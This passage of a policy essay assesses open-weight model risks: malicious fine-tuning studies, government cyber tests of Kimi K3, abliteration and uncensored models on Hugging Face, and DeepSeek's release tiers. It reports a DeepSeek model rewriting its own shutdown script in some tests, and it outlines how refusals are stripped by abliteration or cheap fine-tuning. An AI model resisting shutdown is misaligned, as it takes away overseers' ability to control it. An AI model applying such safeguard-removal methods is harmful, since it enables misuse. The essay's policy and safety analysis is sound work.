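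The lag may not stay this short. AISI warns that its result does not predict when open models will match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models from April 2026 that made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had recorded. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so its result probably understates their ability slightly.

### Developers' attacks on their own models

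If open models follow closed ones within months, the risk depends largely on how dangerous fine-tuning can make a newly released model. OpenAI tried to find out before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe "malicious fine-tuning", in which the developer trains its own model to be as dangerous as possible and then measures the result. They assumed an attacker who had strong technical skills, could collect specialist data and could spend millions of dollars on computing, but lacked the means to build such a model from scratch.

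They first rewarded the larger gpt-oss model for complying with unsafe requests, until it almost never refused. For biology, they also trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist questions, including some that required finding errors another model had inserted into laboratory procedures. On one set of long questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it always refused, while the fine-tuned model beat the human experts' score of about 20 per cent. The fine-tuned model was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

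The team compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged below its "High" danger threshold. For biology, a model reaches that threshold if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. On the four internal biology tests, it beat o3 by one point on one and did worse on the other three. In outside tests with SecureBio, a nonprofit, it performed about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1, a rival open model, with web browsing.

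Training for hacking achieved much less. The team used 264 practice challenges, in which the model had to break into a test system and find a hidden piece of text. Its score on harder, professional-level challenges rose by less than the margin of error. Without hints, it failed every simulated network attack. Most of its failures came from poor time management, clumsy use of tools and giving up too early, which more training on hacking did little to fix. Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve three-quarters of the professional set. An attacker searching for flaws in public code might accept that many attempts, but making them on a live system would probably expose the attacker.

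In its tests of gpt-oss, OpenAI assumed an attacker with far more money and skill than the small groups in the 2023 paper. If OpenAI's researchers could not make the model much more capable than o3, a poorer group was unlikely to do so in 2025, however cheap fine-tuning became. Much of the gain in biology came from removing refusals and adding a browser. This fits the view that fine-tuning is better at bringing out what a model can already do than at adding new abilities.

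The result is less reassuring about later years. OpenAI's researchers acknowledge that their datasets were small, their tools were simple and further pretraining on the removed documents might have achieved more. Most of their questions were harmless substitutes for the difficult steps in an attack, and they did not test whether a novice with the model could do any laboratory work. The cost of this kind of training is also likely to fall. If a $1 million training run halved in price every nine months, it would cost about $10,000 after five years, and the same weights would still be in circulation.

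Thinking Machines Lab carried out a similar study before releasing Inkling in July 2026. The company's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) lists the model's size as 975 billion weights and the minimum GPU memory needed to run even the compressed version as 600 gigabytes. The company fine-tuned the model to bring out its worst-case abilities and had four outside organisations run other tests. It concluded that publishing the weights was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. But it gave no scores from the fine-tuning study, so outsiders cannot tell how close the model came to a dangerous level or how hard the company tried to get it there. The study is therefore much weaker evidence than OpenAI's tests, although both companies were judging models they wanted to release.

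### The government tests of Kimi K3

In July 2026, the British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 shortly before the company published the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports two tests. In one, models had to build working attacks from 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent. The leading American models took full control of the target on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while K3 did so on none.

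The other test simulated an attack on a company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models, and it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directs it to and gives it a way in. Their simulated network had no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a deliberate path through it, so K3 would probably do worse against a well-run company.

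K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The evaluators used the model as Moonshot hosted it and reported no fine-tuning. An attacker who wanted this level of help would have no safeguard to remove, so cheaper fine-tuning would save nothing on that step. The hazard increased because Moonshot published a more capable model. It is unknown how much more capable fine-tuning could make K3. OpenAI's small gains with gpt-oss are a poor guide, since that model was failing at basic tasks that K3 may handle better.

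Such attacks are also cheap to run. AISI estimates that an attempt on this network costs about $46 with GLM-5.2, at the developer's advertised prices, and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, a weaker open model.

### Marginal risk

OpenAI and Thinking Machines both justified releasing their models partly by comparing them with open models that people could already download. This comparison is called the marginal-risk test, and Zhang describes it as central to many risk analyses, citing a 2024 paper by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues. It is the basis for a strong objection to the hazard argument, because a group that can already get the same help from a search engine, a textbook or last year's model gains nothing from a new model, however cheap the new one is to fine-tune.

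Chan and colleagues say that a model can explain research to a layperson and is safer for a malicious user to consult than a human expert, but they do not estimate how much this would help. To measure it, researchers would have to give some people a cheaply fine-tuned model and others an unmodified model and a search engine, then compare how far each group got. OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss compared models with one another and with human experts, which is only a rough substitute. OpenAI also fine-tuned gpt-oss but not the other open models, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it was.

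The test has a weakness when companies apply it to one release after another. Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can add up to a large one even if each looks acceptable. If each of ten releases raises risk by 10 per cent over the one before, every developer can truthfully say that its model adds little, yet risk ends up at 2.6 times its starting level. Wallace and colleagues make the same point and recommend that developers also consider absolute risk. Cheaper fine-tuning complicates the test further because it can make models that are already public more dangerous. A developer that uses those models as its baseline may then treat a rising level of risk as normal.

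### Harm that has already happened

In 2023, Chan and colleagues wrote that the hazards they described had not yet materialised. Some misuse of modified open models has since been documented, most clearly with image generators. Casper and colleagues, citing the Internet Watch Foundation and others, report that modified open-weight models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. They also cite research that found open-weight language models fine-tuned specifically for malicious tasks.

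Evidence about language models in real crimes is harder to interpret. Bengio and colleagues report that criminals and state-associated groups are using AI tools in cyberattacks, and that people use AI for scams, fraud and blackmail. They also say that systematic data on how often these harms occur and how severe they are is still limited. Much of the evidence on cyberattacks comes from AI companies' security analyses. Companies can monitor their own services but not what people do with downloaded weights, so misuse of modified open models could be common without appearing in these analyses.

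None of these cases involves a small group using a fine-tuned model to carry out a chemical attack. The difference in costs may explain why abuse images came first. Making them requires no laboratory, materials or practical training, so computing and data make up most of the cost, and cheaper fine-tuning removes a large share of it. Most of the cost of a chemical attack is in physical work, which a model can at best explain. Fraud and hacking are more like making abuse images, because almost all of the work is done on a computer.

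## Shared fine-tuning and the oversight of modified models

The attackers discussed so far pay for their own fine-tuning. Chan and colleagues also worry about people who share the cost, most of whom mean no harm. A group can train one model together on computers connected over the internet, or its members can fine-tune separate copies and combine the results. Both methods may lead to more models that should be tested but that no one is required to test.

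### Training over the internet

The main difficulty with pooling computers is the connection between them. In the simplest arrangement, every machine holds a copy of the model, trains on its own share of the text and sends its proposed weight adjustments to the others to keep the copies identical. For a model with 10 billion weights at 16 bits each, one set of adjustments is 20 gigabytes. A 400-gigabit-per-second link in a data centre sends this in 0.4 seconds, while a 100-megabit-per-second home connection takes about 27 minutes. A training run can require many thousands of these exchanges.

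Some researchers compress the data that the machines send, while others plan which machine does which part of the work so that less data has to cross the slow links. Chan and colleagues cite one such planning method, by Binhang Yuan and colleagues. With this method, training on a network 100 times slower than a data centre's took only 1.7 to 3.5 times as long, and the way the model learned did not change.

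If a run that takes 3.5 times as long also costs 3.5 times as much, 100 people sharing it would each pay 3.5 per cent of the original price, or $35,000 for a $1 million run. Four people are enough for everyone to pay less than they would alone. Cost sharing matters for expensive runs, but hardly anyone would organise 100 strangers to reduce their own cost from $48 to $1.68.

LoRA, which trains only a small correction to the model, makes slow connections much less of a problem. A full set of adjustments for GPT-3 would take almost eight hours to send over the home connection, but the 35-megabyte LoRA correction would take about three seconds. Participants still need enough memory to hold the frozen model, which is a serious obstacle with the largest open models.

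In 2023, Chan and colleagues thought that much better methods could pool more computing power than even the largest AI companies own. Public projects have been far smaller. In November 2024, the company Prime Intellect finished INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights trained on a trillion tokens by machines on three continents. At six operations per weight per token, that is about 6 × 10²² operations. Covenant-72B, which its makers described in early 2026 as the largest run of its kind, has 72 billion weights and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which took roughly 4.8 × 10²³ operations. In 2024, Meta had used 80 times as many operations to train the largest Llama 3.1 model in its own data centres.

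Pooled training is therefore growing, but volunteers have not caught up with the big companies. The oversight argument can still hold, since it only requires models capable enough to need testing. Covenant-72B also let people contribute computing power without anyone's approval, which is the kind of scattered participation described in the 2023 paper. However, both projects had known organisers whom a regulator could contact.

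### Adding separately trained changes together

People can also share costs without training together at all. If two people fine-tune copies of the same base model, each copy differs from the base by some amount at every weight. In the simplest kind of merging, a third person adds both sets of differences to the base:

merged model = base + first change + second change

If a weight is 0.50 in the base model, one person might raise it to 0.53 by training a copy on a new language, and another might lower it to 0.48 by training a copy to answer medical questions. Adding both changes to the base weight gives a merged weight of 0.50 + 0.03 − 0.02 = 0.51. With LoRA, the changes are already in separate files. The method works best when the two changes mostly affect different weights or move them in compatible directions. If one skill requires raising a weight by 0.03 and the other requires lowering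 it by 0.03, the changes cancel out and both skills may suffer.

Chan and colleagues cite work that combined a model trained on a language with one trained on a task, producing a model that could do the task in that language. This method is useful when nobody has examples of the task in the language. They also suggest that models specialized in, say, code and biology could be merged into one that is good at both, though they call merging on that scale "highly speculative".

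Merging makes testing harder because the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of changes being combined. From 100 published changes to the same base model, people can make 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. An inspector could test all 100 changes separately without testing any of these combinations. Merging also needs no further training, so there may be no large computing bill to draw attention to it.

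### The oversight argument

Chan and colleagues' argument depends on the difficulty of testing models. They say that more capable models would not increase the hazard if someone could reliably test all of them before release, but they doubt that this is practical. Even a compulsory scheme would not catch every serious risk, and a thorough test may need experts in many subjects working for a long time. A dedicated organisation testing models for scattered, possibly anonymous developers might not keep up.

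How bad this is depends on the threshold for testing and how much of the testing can be automated. To illustrate with invented prices, testing 6,500 models at $100,000 each would cost $650 million, while automated tests at $100 each would cost $650,000. In 2023 automated testing was still at an early stage.

When a modification only removes a model's safeguards, the modified model can do roughly what the original could, but refuses less. A developer that tests its own model with the refusals removed therefore learns most of what it would learn by testing each modified copy separately. This shortcut does not work when someone adds new knowledge or skills, or for merged models.

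### What Hugging Face hosts

Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported that Hugging Face had more than 6,500 models in July with tags such as "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic", which mean that someone has removed the safeguards. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) put the number of abliterated models at over 6,000 in May, up from about 600 in 2024.

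In 2024, Andrew Arditi and colleagues found that a small part of a model's internal activity largely determines whether it refuses a request. Abliteration finds that part and edits the model's weights to suppress it. This is not fine-tuning in the usual sense, because it doesn't require training the model on any harmful examples. Free tools now do it automatically. Cheaper fine-tuning played little part in this growth, so the figures support the 2023 paper's warning about oversight much better than its account of the cause. The people modifying these models also didn't need to pool their computers, since a company had already paid to train the original model.

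The count is limited evidence because it includes versions of the same model in different formats and measures uploads, not use or harm. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote one of the removal tools, told Stokel-Walker that it simply "turns a model into an answering machine". Security professionals have legitimate reasons to want such a model, because a more cautious one may refuse to help them test their own systems.

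Some of the models are capable, though. Many of the recent ones derive from GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August 2026. According to Stokel-Walker, Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 built working attacks on known browser flaws in 12 per cent of attempts and, in a separate set of tests, complied with every harmful request once its safeguards were removed. 商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「說不說」模型* (2026) reported that a start-up called Abliteration sells access to a version of the same model for work that includes offensive hacking. The company does block text about child sexual abuse and self-harm.

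Hugging Face forbids models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. Removing a model's refusals does not necessarily break that rule, because the rule depends on what the maker designed the model to do. In early October, the platform took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. It left up another uncensored version from the same uploader, which users could access after accepting a page of conditions. It also left up other people's models that were openly for offensive use, and did not answer questions about why it treated the models differently.

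Hugging Face had acted similarly on tools for making sexual deepfakes. When reporters sent it links for Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, it removed some of the models and left others. Both cases suggest that the platform responds to individual complaints more than it enforces its rules across the site.

Takedowns can still help by making modified models harder to find for people who would not bother to make their own, although a platform cannot remove copies they have already downloaded. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that this is different from offering the results to everyone.

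### Where the law puts responsibility

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, such as documenting how it was made. Providers of the most capable models have further duties, including assessing serious risks. Under European Commission guidelines published in July 2025, someone who modifies another developer's model generally becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The modifier's duties then cover only the modification.

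Take a model with 70 billion weights that its developer trained on 7 trillion tokens. The original training took

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (7 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations

and a third of that is about 9.8 × 10²³. Fine-tuning the model with LoRA on 10 million tokens takes four operations per weight per token:

4 × (70 × 10⁹) × 10⁷ = 2.8 × 10¹⁸ operations

This is 350,000 times below the threshold. To cross it, the user would have to run LoRA on 3.5 trillion tokens, half as much text as the developer used to train the original model. Abliteration takes even less computation. If finding the relevant activity means running the model on 25,000 tokens of text, that takes about 3.5 × 10¹⁵ operations, which is some 280 million times below the threshold.

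Harder attacks also fall below the threshold. When O'Brien and colleagues trained biology back into their filtered models, they used about one token for every 1,800 in the original training, about 600 times below the threshold. The threshold covers people who more or less rebuild a model, but almost nobody who removes its safeguards or gives it a dangerous speciality.

The Commission would gain little by only lowering the threshold. A threshold low enough to catch abliteration would also turn every volunteer who adapts a model to a minority language into a regulated provider. A rule based on the effect of a change, such as whether it removes safeguards, would fit the danger better, but someone would have to examine each model, which the shortage of testers makes difficult. Criminal law still applies to what people do with a modified model, but the authorities can enforce it only if they can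 find those people.

American federal law requires less. According to 商傳媒, the Trump administration introduced a voluntary scheme for pre-release safety checks in August 2026, but it does not cover open models. As of early September, no federal policy required developers to build particular safeguards into their models.

Export controls are poorly suited to this problem. A government can stop a company from shipping chips or sending secret weights abroad, but it can't use export controls to stop people from downloading weights that are already on a public website. An American rule issued in January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, but it exempted published weights. In May 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule. Chip controls can slow the pretraining of new models and make the largest ones harder to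 run, but they do little to stop someone from fine-tuning a mid-sized model on a single graphics card. American controls also can't prevent a Chinese company from publishing the models it has trained.

### Control at the moment of release

The original developer is therefore the one party that is easy to identify and can act before the weights spread. On 3 December 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of how it would decide which weights to release. It said it remained committed to open weights, but it now requires separate approvals for offering a model through its own service and for publishing the weights, as ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) explains.

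DeepSeek looks at four dangers: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control over the model. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), it grades a model separately for each danger, so a model could be in the lowest tier for chemical and biological weapons and the highest for cyberattacks. The conditions below follow the more detailed account by 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*.

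| Tier | Compared with other models | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Ordinary evaluation |
| L2 | Level with or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading models | Analysis against "red lines", strict safeguards and approval by an ethics committee; DeepSeek also considers a staged release |
| L3 | Level with or above the leading models | No release unless the analysis documents a safety margin below the red lines |

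DeepSeek also says it will test every model it intends to publish without the filters that protect its own service. In recent tests by Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40 per cent of tests without the provider's safeguards and in 12 per cent with them, ChinaTechNews reports. Switching off outside filters is a weaker test than the malicious fine-tuning OpenAI tried on gpt-oss, because any refusals trained into the weights remain. If DeepSeek runs only this test, it will underestimate what an abliterated copy would do.

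Another weakness of the tiers is that their thresholds rise as models improve. Suppose the best open model scores 60 on a hacking test and the best closed model scores 80. A new DeepSeek model that scores 70 is in L2 and needs special approval. Once it is public, the best open score is 70, and a later model that scores 69 is only in L1. If the best closed model has reached 95 by then, a model that scores 85 is in L2, although it would have been in L3 a year earlier. The red lines are meant to stay fixed, but a model in L1 doesn't need the red-line analysis. DeepSeek does plan to record each model's cumulative contribution to risk as well as its marginal one, so it could catch the drift if it acts on those records.

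Outsiders have few ways to check whether it does. The ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from DeepSeek's management and staff, and can invite outside experts. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, questions whether companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests. The document was no longer on DeepSeek's website by 4 December, according to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), which gave no reason for the removal. It is unclear whether the policy is in force.

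DeepSeek took its red lines from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Concordia and Z.ai have since written a companion to it for open-weight models. There, Tse and colleagues define red lines as unacceptable outcomes and add "yellow lines", which are early signs that a developer should tighten its precautions. They want developers to set the warning levels lower for open models than for closed ones. A company that runs its own service can accept a somewhat more dangerous model because it has filters and monitoring, which an open release lacks, to reduce the risk.

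Chan, Bucknall, Bradley and Krueger also describe a risk that involves no bad intent. Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safeguards, so a hospital or bank could weaken them without noticing. If the developer later fixes a fault in the original model, modified copies keep the fault unless their users choose to install the fix.

The framework leaves out loss of control on the grounds that there is no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. Concordia's own shutdown test is some evidence against this, since the model misbehaved more than three times as often without the provider's safeguards. One staged test is weak evidence, but DeepSeek's decision to include loss of control looks safer. Z.ai, the other partner that helped write the framework, is also in an awkward position because it made GLM-5.3, the model behind many of the uncensored versions on Hugging Face.

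### The case against restricting release

Opponents of restrictions can point out that closed models have much the same weakness. In a 2023 study that Chan and colleagues cite, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues got past the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples through OpenAI's own service, for less than 20 cents. A law aimed only at published weights would not cover this method. A company that discovers such misuse can close the offender's account and improve its filters, but the result is still a reason not to treat a closed model as safe by default.

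Restrictions would also hinder some research. Tse and colleagues note that some studies of how models work internally need direct access to the weights, and that red teams, who attack a system to find its faults, can imitate real attackers better when they have the same model and tools. In the abliteration research, for example, outsiders who could examine open models discovered how fragile refusals were. Developers can now test for this weakness, but the discovery also made safeguards much easier to remove.

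The independence that downloadable models give users is harder to replace. A hospital that runs a model on its own computers can keep patient records in the building. A company abroad that has downloaded a model can keep using it even if the supplier raises its prices or the supplier's government cuts off service. Research access granted by a developer provides neither benefit.

The main reply is that nobody can take back published weights. If a developer delays a model by six months and it proves harmless, users lose six months of access, whereas the danger from publishing a model that proves dangerous lasts for as long as anyone keeps a copy.

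This argument supports delay and staged release more than permanent secrecy, and it is strongest for a model well ahead of anything already public. If another company is about to publish an equally capable model, waiting achieves very little unless that company waits too. DeepSeek's tiers partly reflect this, since they are strictest for the models with the fewest rivals. According to 观察者网, Alibaba and Tencent say they will instead reduce the hacking ability of their advanced models to make open release safer.
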